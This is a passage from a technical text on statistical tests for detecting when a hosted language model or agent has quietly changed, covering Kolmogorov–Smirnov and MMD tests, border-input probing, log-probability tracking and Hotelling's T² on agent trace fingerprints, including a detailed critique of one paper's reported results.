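A team with nothing but stored text can reduce each reply to a number, such as its length, and compare the distributions of that number. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this. Let $F(t)$ be the share of old texts with a value of at most $t$, and $G(t)$ the share of new ones. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_t |F(t) - G(t)|.$$

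It can detect a change in the spread of lengths even when the average length stays the same.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, applied this test to word count, sentiment, vocabulary and other features of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They replaced a growing share of one OpenAI model's texts with texts from its successor and checked whether the test detected each small step. With 11,000 texts in each sample, the test on word count detected 97% of the steps in which 3% of the texts changed. With 22,000 texts, it detected 84% of the 2% steps and none of the 1% steps.

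The failure at 1% is unsurprising. With samples of 22,000, $D$ must exceed about 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level, and replacing 1% of the texts changes the true gap by at most 0.01.

These figures are only a rough guide to power, because successive steps reused most of the same texts. Word count was also an unusually good feature for this pair of models, because the successor's texts averaged about 284 tokens and the older model's about 107. It would not detect an update that left length unchanged. Tests on several other features detected nothing in the smaller samples, even when 10% of the texts changed.

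Testing many features at once avoids having to guess which one will reveal a change. Dima and colleagues did this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 11,000 texts, they detected every 4% step but missed every 3% step, although testing word count alone had detected most of the 3% steps.

Dima and colleagues also measured the sentiment of 3,000 book reviews after adding a system prompt instruction that told Llama 3 70B to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, although individual reviews looked ordinary. A comparison of averages would need only about 190 reviews per version to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. Sentiment also fell, to 0.48, when the statement said "brightest and happiest" instead. The test detected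 both changes, but a team could not have inferred the added text from the direction of the shift.

The three approaches suit different kinds of access:

| Test | What it needs | What it compares | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | Text from both versions | Tokens or characters at each position | Median of 77% with 250 replies per version |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One API reply per prompt; a local copy with token probabilities | How probable the local copy considers each reply's tokens | 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies, averaged over shares of altered requests |
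| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on word count | Text from both versions | Length only | 97% of 3% steps with 11,000 texts per version |

The last column doesn't rank them, because the three experiments used different models, changes and measures of success.

### The objection that these tests flag harmless rewording

A test on wording will react to a paraphrase, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) notes that its own word-overlap measures can overstate drift for this reason. These measures can also understate drift, because a very small change in wording can change a reply's meaning.

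The Hamming kernel is especially sensitive to small insertions, because one extra character at the start misaligns everything after it. Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Hugging Face's hosted copy of Mistral 7B. The MMD test detected a difference in every trial, while the rank test did so in only 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. When they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

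This was a real change in the output distribution, so the test result was not a false positive. Whether the change matters depends on how the text is used. A missing space doesn't matter to someone reading a paragraph, but a missing leading space can stop Python code from running.

Before running the test, a team can remove differences it knows are harmless, for example by trimming spaces or converting text to lower case. The test then can't detect changes in whatever the team removed, so the team should choose these steps according to how people or programs use the output.

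There is little evidence here for comparing meanings instead of words. Dima and colleagues tried sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. When 10% of 11,000 texts changed, the embeddings revealed half of the steps, while word count revealed all of them. But the researchers had compressed each embedding to a single number, which probably discarded most of the meaning. A semantic kernel that used the whole vector might do better. A monitor will need some tolerance for small changes whichever kernel it uses.

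### What a rejection tells an operator

A rejection is evidence that the two samples came from different distributions, but it doesn't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or sampling settings could cause a rejection even when the model was the same. They say their test alone can't distinguish a substituted model from added tools, document retrieval or other changes in the serving software.

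The mismatch can even be on the auditor's side. The standard software for running Llama-3.1 locally inserted the current date into every prompt, but the APIs that Gao and colleagues tested apparently did not. They noticed because the prompts differed in length, and they changed their local setup to match. An operator should therefore check the exact prompt and settings before blaming the provider.

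A rejection also doesn't show whether the model got worse. On a set of 20 programming problems, Gao and colleagues' test rejected Fireworks' copy of Llama-3.1 8B every time, though its accuracy was 68%, compared with 67% for the reference model. The test rejected Groq's copy, which had an accuracy of only 26%, almost as consistently. An operator could not have determined from the p-values alone which of the two needed urgent attention.

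The size of the MMD is more informative, but it explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed between versions, and it did not reliably indicate which version was better. Gao and colleagues recommend reading the outputs when the MMD is large. Since the overall MMD is an average over prompts, an operator can start with the prompts that contributed most and confirm the differences on fresh samples.

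If the test does not reject, the operator needs to know its power against the changes that matter. With 250 replies, a failure to reject is almost no evidence against a switch to an 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B.

The data must also include the behaviour of interest. Most of these tests compare the text that a customer receives. If the refund agent sends the same message whether or not it looked up the order, no kernel applied to its messages will reveal the missing lookups. To detect them, the operator would have to apply the test to the agent's tool calls.

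## Choosing prompts that are most sensitive to change

Model Equality Testing detected an 8-bit copy of a model far better with French prompts than with English ones, so a test's power depends on its prompts as well as its statistic. Many prompts reveal almost nothing because the model gives the same answer before and after nearly any update. On others, the model is so close to switching between answers that a tiny change in the weights alters its answer.

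### An example with two tokens

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With only two tokens, A and B, the probability of A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}},$$

where $g$ is A's logit minus B's. The temperature $T$ is a setting that controls how random the choice is. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the token with the higher logit.

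Suppose an update lowers $g$ by 0.1. A team knows the old probability of A exactly and tests for a fall at the 5% level:

| Prompt | Temperature | A before | A after | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B tied | 1 | 50% | 47.5% | about 2,500 |
| A ahead by 3 | 1 | 95.3% | 94.8% | about 13,000 |
| A and B tied | 0.1 | 50% | 26.9% | about 30 |
| A ahead by 3 | 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | more than ten trillion |

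Lowering the temperature makes the tied prompt far more sensitive and the other prompt useless. At a temperature of 0.01, the updated model answers the tied prompt with B almost every time. Five runs are enough to detect the change, because the old model would give B five times in a row only 3% of the time.

How close a tie must be to reveal a change depends on the temperature. If A had been ahead by 0.2, the update would have left it ahead by 0.1, and at a temperature of 0.01 the model would have answered A both before and after.

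### The signal-to-noise ratio of a prompt

Chauvin and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole vocabulary and to any small change in the weights. Suppose an update moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $h$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the token probabilities with respect to the weights, so the probabilities change by about $\varepsilon Jh$. The Fisher information $I$ measures how precisely each output reveals those probabilities, and it is larger when sampling noise is lower. Together they give the prompt's squared signal-to-noise ratio:

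$$\text{SNR}^2 = h^\top J^\top I\, J\, h.$$

The best possible test knows the old and new probabilities in advance and compares how well each explains the outputs. With $n$ runs, its power is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\;\text{SNR} - z_\alpha\right).$$

This has the same form as the power formula for a pass-rate test. A prompt with twice the signal-to-noise ratio needs a quarter of the runs. No choice of statistic can make up for a ratio close to zero.

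For a softmax, the ratio has a simpler form. If $v_i$ is the rate at which token $i$'s logit changes as the weights move in direction $h$, then

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big[\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes across the tokens the model might produce. With two tokens it equals $p(1-p)(v_A - v_B)^2$. It is zero when all the logits change by the same amount, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

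As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the ratio depends on whether tokens tie for first place. If one token is ahead by $\Delta$, the probability of any other token shrinks like $e^{-\Delta/T}$. This is faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero. If two or more tokens tie, the variance approaches a positive value and the ratio grows without limit, unless the update moves all the tied logits by the same amount. Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such a tie "border inputs".

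Even with an unlimited ratio, detecting a change can take more than one run. If an update removes one of two tied tokens, every later run gives the other, but an unchanged model would also give that token in all $n$ runs with probability $2^{-n}$. The theory covers only small changes and the first token of each reply.

Exact ties between logits should be extremely rare, since logits are real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they find to rounding and to small variations in the calculation, which depends partly on what other requests the server is handling. These variations can change the output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of one input, even though it always chose its most likely token.

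The search for sensitive inputs predates chatbots. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) slightly altered ordinary inputs to make a neural network's output as sensitive as possible to its weights. This method detected tampering more than 99% of the time with fewer than ten queries, but a customer needs the original weights to compute the inputs.

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses inputs close to the boundary between two classes of image to detect tampering with a model. If tampering changes the label of each input with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability that none of $s$ labels changes is $(1-p)^s$. For a 99% chance of detection, a team needs seven inputs if $p$ is 50% and 459 if $p$ is 1%. In experiments with handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label, while 79% of the boundary images did for one network and one kind of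 compression.

### Finding and using border inputs

A customer can find border inputs by trial and error, without the weights. Chauvin and colleagues' method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), has three steps:

1. Send many short prompts, most of them a single token, three times each at temperature 0. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each border input 50 more times and store the first tokens as a reference.
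3. Later, send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the reference.

Three tries per prompt is sensible for the search. If one prompt in a hundred is a border input with two equally likely outputs, finding each one takes about 400 requests with two or three tries per prompt, and about 457 with four.

In the theoretical version of the last step, the test reports a change whenever one sample contains a token that the other lacks. With three new runs per prompt, that rule would give far too many false alarms. A prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same token in all three runs a quarter of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would do so in 76% of checks on an unchanged model.

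In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead compute the total variation distance between the old and new answers to each prompt and average it over the prompts. This is much safer, because all five prompts would settle on a single token by chance in only 0.1% of checks.

### Results on TinyChange

The same group built TinyChange, a benchmark of open-weight models altered by known amounts. Some copies have random noise added to their weights or a fraction of the weights removed. Others were fine-tuned for between one and several thousand steps, with one conversation per step. The B3IT experiments used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

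Chauvin and colleagues report each method's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test statistic is higher for a randomly chosen changed model than for a randomly chosen comparison of a model with itself. Guessing gives 0.5. B3IT reached 0.90 for $2.20 a year, with hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, also run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

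These are impressive results for fifteen requests per check, but an AUC of 0.90 would correspond to only about 57% power at a 5% false-alarm rate if the statistic were normally distributed with the same spread whether or not the model had changed. An hourly monitor needs a much lower false-alarm rate, so each check would have less power. The monitor would have to rely on a change lasting long enough to show up in many checks.

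### Results on live services

Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91 (69%).

The monitoring trial used an earlier list of 93 endpoints. The researchers selected 53 with at least one border input and checked them daily for 23 days. They found lasting changes on eight, including one that Together AI had redirected to a newer model. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the group's log-probability study. But the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, and eight is a small number. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, after a setup cost of less than half a cent.

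The search found no border inputs on 29 of the 131 endpoints. These included the copies of Llama-3.1-8B at Cerebras and SambaNova, although several other providers' copies of the same model had border inputs. This may be because some services calculate more consistently. A perfectly deterministic service would have no border inputs at temperature 0, since each prompt would always get the same answer. It would also be easier to monitor, because a single different answer would prove that something had changed.

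Reasoning models cause a different problem because they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and B3IT needs to see the first token of that reasoning. Amazon Bedrock hid this reasoning for two OpenAI models, so the researchers could not test them. Anthropic's migration guide describes a reasoning field that stays empty unless the customer requests a summary. Customers can turn reasoning off, but only at the "high" effort setting or below.

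Customers can't choose the temperature for some newer models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the setting, and OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. If such a model samples at a temperature of 1, the tied prompt in the two-token example needs about 2,500 runs, compared with about 30 at a temperature of 0.1.

The short-choice prompts of Miao and colleagues are an alternative for these models. When asked to pick a number at random, a model tends to choose some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. The answers vary without any special temperature setting. Each check takes 250 requests, and it is unclear how well the method would detect small updates.

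### Reading the probabilities directly

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In their earlier study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token of output, and ignored which token came back. They recorded the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 tokens that the service listed. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the old and new samples, and $m$ tokens appear in total, the statistic is

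$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

A token missing from one reply's list gets the lowest value on that list. Shuffling the old and new replies gives the p-value.

The random choice of a token adds no noise to log probabilities, though they still fluctuate between identical requests. In the two-token example at a temperature of 1, the update moves A's log probability from −0.69 to −0.74. If individual readings varied by about 0.02, the average of ten would be accurate to about 0.006. Ten readings would then be enough to detect this change, compared with about 2,500 sampled tokens.

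The choice of prompt hardly matters here. Among 16 prompts, the longest had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest. Border inputs help mainly when a customer can see only the chosen token.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on an earlier version of TinyChange, with 290 altered copies of five models:

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
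| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The algebra test compares pass rates question by question, so a gain on one question doesn't cancel a loss on another. It did nearly as well as log-probability tracking, and their intervals overlap, but it cost over 2,000 times as much. It may not do this well in general, because in the later B3IT experiments, which used more models and other settings, it was worse than Model Equality Testing at detecting fine-tuning.

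All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. In one small Qwen model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. A claim that a method detects "one step of fine-tuning" therefore means little unless we know which kind of fine-tuning was used.

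The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) did. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

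### Changes that matter and changes that don't

An alarm from either method means that the model or the way the provider serves it has changed, but users may not notice any difference. For example, log-probability tracking found one change, on a model hosted by Chutes, that altered the text of the listed tokens but not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think it was probably a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

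Hardware changes can also trigger alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares replies to a fixed set of prompts. The monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

Each check with the fixed prompts costs more, at 800 short requests, but the same prompts work for every endpoint and remain usable after a change. A team using B3IT may have to search for new prompts after each alarm, because the update may have broken the old ties. It can't simply reuse another model's prompts either, because a border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for another (an odds ratio of 1.07).

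Prompts with stable answers are better for tests that should ignore harmless changes in serving. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts that a model recalls the same way every time, even if it is always wrong. Four models matched their own stored answers 84–93% of the time and one another's 44–79% of the time.

The test flags a substitution when there are more mismatches than the original model's inconsistency would explain. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions with a model from the same price tier or a cheaper one. It gave no false alarms in 16 controls, though a test with a false-alarm rate as high as 17% could produce the same result. A slightly fine-tuned model would probably recall most of the same facts, so this design is unsuitable for detecting small drift.

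### Drift on other prompts

Chauvin and colleagues expect most changes to affect the first token of any reply, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model. This is reasonable, and the TinyChange results support it, since the prompts were unrelated to the training data. But the argument applies only to changes in the weights, and several of the incidents described earlier were changes in how the model was served.

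The misrouting at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A check of fifteen requests would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one that went to the wrong server, and one odd answer among fifteen would barely change the average. A provider could also route only long requests, or only those on certain subjects, to a different model. A monitor that sends only single-token prompts would never reach that model.

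Both methods may also miss faults in how a service picks tokens. Log-probability tracking uses only the token probabilities, so it could miss a fault that occurs after the service has calculated them. B3IT does check the chosen token, but it does so at temperature 0. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, and they suspect that services handle 0 as a special case. If so, B3IT may bypass the code that ordinary requests use. Neither method would detect a change that only makes replies end sooner.

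Even a change in the weights can go undetected. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's experiments, very light compression lowered a classifier's accuracy by 0.02% but did not change the predicted class of any input they had chosen.

A bare one-token prompt also leaves out the refund agent's instructions and tools, so it can't reveal a change in either. A team could instead search its own tickets for border inputs, where the agent is almost equally likely to look up the order or pay at once. Suppose an update lowers the logit for looking up, relative to paying, by 0.2 on every ticket. At a temperature of 1, lookups would fall from 50% to 45% on a balanced ticket, and from 90% to 88% on a typical one. Detecting the first fall with 80% power takes about 1,240 runs of each version, compared with about 3,180 for the second. The team would still need ordinary tickets to estimate how much the agent's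 behaviour had changed for customers, because it chose the balanced ones for their sensitivity to change.

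## Multivariate tests on execution traces

The refund agent sends customers the same message whether or not it looked up the order, so only its traces contain evidence of the change. Traces are hard to compare directly because each one mixes text, tool calls and costs, and an agent rarely produces the same one twice. One solution is to summarise each trace as a short list of numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint, and test whether the average fingerprint has changed.

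### From a trace to a fingerprint

In a typical run, the refund agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, pays the refund and writes a reply. When it skips the lookup, it takes three steps instead of four. Three simple features of the trace then have these values:

| Feature | Run with a lookup | Run without | Average before the update | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups as a share of steps | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
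| Refunds as a share of steps | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.258 | 0.283 |
| Number of steps | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The update changes all three averages, but any one of these features is enough to show whether the agent looked up the order. This redundancy can also prevent multivariate tests from working, because they use the inverse of the covariance matrix. The matrix has no inverse if one feature is an exact linear function of the others, as with shares that always add up to one. A team has to drop or combine such features before testing.

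Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* defines a much longer fingerprint:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Tools | Share of steps that call each tool |
| Structure | Number of steps, depth of nested tool calls, number of reasoning branches |
| Output | Length in tokens, a complexity score such as reading level |
| Actions | Share of steps of each type |
| Errors | Whether any step failed, share of failed steps followed by a successful one |
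| Efficiency | Total cost, average cost per step |

Nine of these features are single numbers. The software uses 14 numbers in total, which leaves five for all the tools and action types. Bhardwaj doesn't explain how those five would cover an agent with ten tools.

This fingerprint does not record the sequence of events. If the refund agent began paying before it looked up the order, every feature in the table would stay the same, although the lookup could no longer prevent a wrong payment. An online guide to the software lists the sequence of tool calls and the success or failure of the run among the features, but the definition in *Token-Efficient Testing* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes neither.

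It is easy to add a feature that depends on order. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, study agents that repair software, and number the stages of a repair in their logical order, from setting up to submitting the fix. If $s_t$ is the stage at step $t$ of a run with $m$ steps, the average movement between stages is

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} |s_t - s_{t-1}|.$$

The refund agent's steps are numbered 1 for reading, 2 for looking up, 3 for paying and 4 for replying. A normal run (1, 2, 3, 4) has an average movement of 1. A run that pays before looking up (1, 3, 2, 4) has an average movement of 1.67.

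### Hotelling's T²

The standard test for a change in several averages at once is Hotelling's T², which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1931 as a generalisation of Student's t-test. Suppose a team has $n_1$ fingerprints from the old version and $n_2$ from the new one, with averages $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$. Let $S$ be the pooled covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within each version. The statistic is

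$$T^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\bar f_1 - \bar f_2)^\top S^{-1} (\bar f_1 - \bar f_2).$$

Hotelling's two-sample T² statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two sample averages, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of runs. With one feature, it is the square of the ordinary t statistic.

If the fingerprints follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix in both versions, a rescaled $T^2$ follows an F distribution. With $p$ features,

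$$F = \frac{n_1+n_2-p-1}{p\,(n_1+n_2-2)}\,T^2$$

has $p$ and $n_1+n_2-p-1$ degrees of freedom. When the true averages differ by a Mahalanobis distance $\Delta$, the distribution shifts upwards and becomes a non-central F, with non-centrality

$$\lambda = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\Delta^2.$$

The power is the probability that this shifted distribution exceeds the threshold for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$.

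With 50 runs of each version and a distance of 0.8, $\lambda = 25 \times 0.64 = 16$. Suppose the whole change is in one feature, and the team adds others that have not changed and are uncorrelated with it. The distance stays at 0.8 and $\lambda$ at 16, but the power at a 5% false-alarm rate falls:

| Features in the test | $T^2$ must exceed | Power with 50 runs of each version | Runs of each version for 80% power |
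|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 98% | about 26 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 87% | about 43 |
| 14 | 29.2 | 65% | about 64 |

Each irrelevant feature adds noise to $T^2$, so the threshold has to rise. For the refund agent, the fall in lookups corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance of about 0.74. With 50 runs of each version, adding thirteen irrelevant features to the lookup test would cut its power from about 95% to about 57%.

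As with pass rates, giving both versions the same tickets removes the noise from differences between tickets. Suppose the number of steps has a standard deviation of 3 between tickets and 1 between runs of the same ticket, and an update adds one step to every run. With a different set of 50 tickets for each version, the test has only about 35% power. If both versions run the same 50 tickets, the team can subtract one fingerprint from the other for each ticket and test whether the average difference is zero, which raises the power to almost 100%.

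Many fingerprint features are shares, counts or yes/no values, so fingerprints are not normally distributed. *Hotelling T²*, a documentation page for the agent-testing tool Shadow, recommends the permutation version of the test for small, clearly non-normal samples. If $b$ of the $B$ shuffles give a $T^2$ at least as large as the observed one, Shadow's p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, which is never zero.

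A small sample with many features also gives a poor estimate of the covariance matrix. Shadow replaces $S$ with a blend,

$$(1-r)\,S + r\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{p}\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\operatorname{tr}(S)/p$ is the average variance of the features, and the data determine the weight $r$. The blend makes the matrix easier to invert, but the F distribution is then only an approximation. The documentation warns that this can't restore power when there are too few runs.

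### One combined test or a test for each feature

A team can instead test each feature separately, with a Bonferroni correction. The better choice depends on how the change is spread across the features. These figures again assume uncorrelated features, 50 runs of each version and a total distance of 0.8:

| Features | $T^2$, in either case | Separate tests, one feature changes | Separate tests, all features change equally |
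|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 91% | 69% |
| 14 | 65% | 84% | 36% |

Separate tests are better when one feature changes a lot, such as when an agent stops using a tool, but $T^2$ is better when many features each change a little, because it combines the evidence across them.

$T^2$ is also much better than separate tests at detecting changes that break a usual correlation. In the earlier example, steps and cost had a correlation of 0.9, and an update raised one average by half a standard deviation and lowered the other by the same amount. With only ten runs of each version, $T^2$ detects this change about 99% of the time. A separate test on either feature detects it about 12% of the time, because neither average has moved far.

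Separate tests show which measurement changed, whereas a large $T^2$ indicates only that some combination of averages has shifted. If the test on lookups rejects, an operator knows to read traces in which the agent skipped one. Several tests can still reject for the same reason, since skipping a lookup also makes the trace shorter and cheaper.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction gives separate tests a little more power than the plain Bonferroni correction, with the same limit $\alpha$ on the probability of any false alarm. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$, the next smallest with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The chance of at least one alarm is unchanged, because the first threshold is the same under both corrections, but once one test has raised an alarm, Holm–Bonferroni can find further features that changed.

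A team that doesn't know what kind of change to expect can use both designs and split the false-alarm rate equally between them. In the example with 14 features, this lowers the power of the separate tests to detect a change in one feature from 84% to 78%, a small loss in return for covering changes spread across many features.

### The AgentAssay experiment

In the most prominent result for this approach, Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power where pass/fail tests had none. The experiments used agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4. Their tasks were online shopping, customer support and writing code.

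Bhardwaj first measured ordinary variation with 50 runs of every model and task in each of seven configurations, 5,250 runs in total. The tasks were short, with average token use ranging from 106 per run for Llama-4-Maverick to 561 for Mistral-Large-3. Mistral-Large-3's token use also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 346 tokens.

The second part compared five ways of checking for a regression. It covered ten combinations of model and task, using every model except Phi-4, and repeated each check 25 times:

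| Check | Average runs | Average cost | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Pass rate, stopping early | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Stopping early, with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with a number of runs based on the agent's variability | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The zeros are unsurprising because every run passed. The 86% is much harder to interpret, because Bhardwaj doesn't specify what change the test was meant to detect. Nobody deliberately altered the agents, and the paper describes experiments with induced regressions as still in preparation. Bhardwaj says only that the power figure "measures sensitivity to behavioral changes". The proofs in the appendix don't identify the change either.

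The meaning of the 86% depends on which traces the test compared. If both samples came from the same unchanged agent, it is a false-alarm rate, and the test is useless. If they came from different models, the differences were easy to detect, since one model used five times as many tokens as another. A null test would help settle this, but Bhardwaj gives no false-alarm rate for the fingerprint test.

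With 20 runs of each version and all 14 features, $T^2$ has 86% power at a distance of about 1.8, more than twice the distance in the examples above. With only five combined features, it has the same power at about 1.3. Either distance would be a large change for an agent that nobody had altered.

The paper also contradicts itself in several places:

- The text says that basing the number of runs on variability raised power from 0.79 to 0.80, and gives 0.98 for the full system. The table has 0.86 for both of the first two and 0.94 for the full system.
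- A fixed check of 100 runs, repeated 25 times on ten combinations, would take 25,000 runs. The paper reports 7,605 trials in total. Either the repetitions reused traces, so they were not independent, or a "trial" sometimes means something other than a run.
- The full system supposedly achieved 94% power without running the agent. But the paper's own theorem on stored traces says that testing a new version generally requires new runs, because no traces of that version may exist yet.
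- One example says that a fixed test needs about 109 runs. The paper's formula gives about 189 with the same inputs, so the example understates how many runs early stopping would save.

The mismatch between the 79% and 86% power values probably comes from an incomplete revision. In the record of a version published on March 3, 2026, Bhardwaj gives 6,500 trials, a cost of $59.64 and 79% power. The later paper has 7,605 trials, a cost of $227 and a headline power of 86%, but one figure caption still has 79%.

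The rule for choosing the number of runs has a more serious error. With $\hat\sigma^2$ for the total variance of the fingerprint and $q$ for the number of combined features, it is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\hat\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} + \frac{q+1}{2}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance $\Delta$ is already measured in standard deviations, so this formula counts the variance twice. Recording the agent's costs in cents instead of dollars would multiply their variance by 10,000 and raise the recommended number of runs, even though the agent had not changed.

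In Bhardwaj's example of a stable agent, the formula gives a sample size of five runs to detect a distance of 0.5 with 90% power when five features are combined. Calculating the sample size from the non-central F distribution instead gives more than 130 runs of each version. The full procedure adds a minimum and a safety margin, which raise the recommended number to 22 runs, but the power would still be only about 18%.

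The public software doesn't clarify what the test does. Bhardwaj's example on the package's page computes the distance between old and new fingerprints but bases its verdict on the pass rate alone. A team that copied this example would measure the refund agent's drift but still pass the agent.

The experiment therefore provides no usable estimate of how often fingerprints detect drift. This limitation comes from the experiment rather than from Hotelling's test, and a team can calculate the test's power for any change it specifies.

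### Changes that a fingerprint test misses

Bhardwaj also claims that the fingerprint test is "strictly more powerful" for detecting behavioural regressions, arguing that it measures every change in behaviour at once, including changes in the pass rate. But the proof treats the pass rate as one of the fingerprint's features, while the definition of the fingerprint does not include it.

Suppose the refund agent starts paying the wrong amount but still calls the same tools, takes the same number of steps and writes replies of the same length at the same cost. The pass rate falls, but the average fingerprint stays the same, so the $T^2$ test raises an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate.

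Adding the pass rate to the fingerprint would solve the problem in this example, but the test would still not always be more powerful than a test on the pass rate alone. If only the pass rate changed, the other features would add noise, and the pass-rate test would be more powerful.

Like the Mahalanobis distance, $T^2$ compares only averages. To detect a change in spread, a team can add squared features or apply MMD to the fingerprints with a universal kernel. Both usually need more runs than $T^2$ to detect a simple change in averages.

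A change in spread can cause a different problem when the samples differ in size. Suppose a team compares 200 stored runs with 20 new ones, and the new version has the same average number of steps but twice the standard deviation. A test on that feature with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would reject about 25% of the time. The agent has changed, but an operator who concluded that the average had moved would be wrong. When the samples are the same size, the rejection rate stays close to 5%.

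Reducing the number of features can also make a change harder to detect. Principal component analysis replaces correlated features with uncorrelated combinations, ordered by how much they vary. Bhardwaj keeps enough combinations to explain 95% of the variance and discards the rest. In preliminary experiments, this reduced fingerprints of 20 to 40 features to between three and eight combinations. Discarding noise this way can raise power, but a change may be easiest to see in a combination that normally varies little, and those are the ones discarded.

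The 95% rule can fail badly in the example of steps and cost. After standardising the two features, the two combinations are their sum, which explains 95% of the variance, and their difference, which explains 5%, so the rule keeps only the sum. If steps rise by half a standard deviation and cost falls by the same amount, the sum doesn't change. A test on the sum would have 5% power with any number of runs, whereas a test on both features would have 99% power with ten runs of each version.

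If the features aren't standardised, the first combination would be almost entirely the token count, and the 95% rule would discard everything about which tools the agent used. This is because a token count with a standard deviation of 346 has a variance of about 120,000, while the variance of a share can't exceed 0.25. Bhardwaj's definition gives length and cost in their natural units, although a later proof assumes that every feature lies between 0 and 1.

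A team that uses fingerprints should therefore start with a few features it has a reason to monitor, put them on a common scale, and test them both separately and together. For the refund agent, the features might be whether it looked up the order, whether it did so before paying, and how many steps it took.

### Identifying a model from its traces

Attempts to identify which model is behind an agent provide better evidence that traces reveal differences between models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* for coding agents. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. A customer often runs the harness locally and can see every step, while the model runs on a provider's servers.

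The LIDAR method uses three pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal but differ in one condition, such as an instruction or the result of a command. One pair tests whether the agent checks its edits, another tests how it recovers from a temporary failure, and the third tests what it does when the written specification conflicts with the tests. The traces from all six tasks together make one fingerprint.

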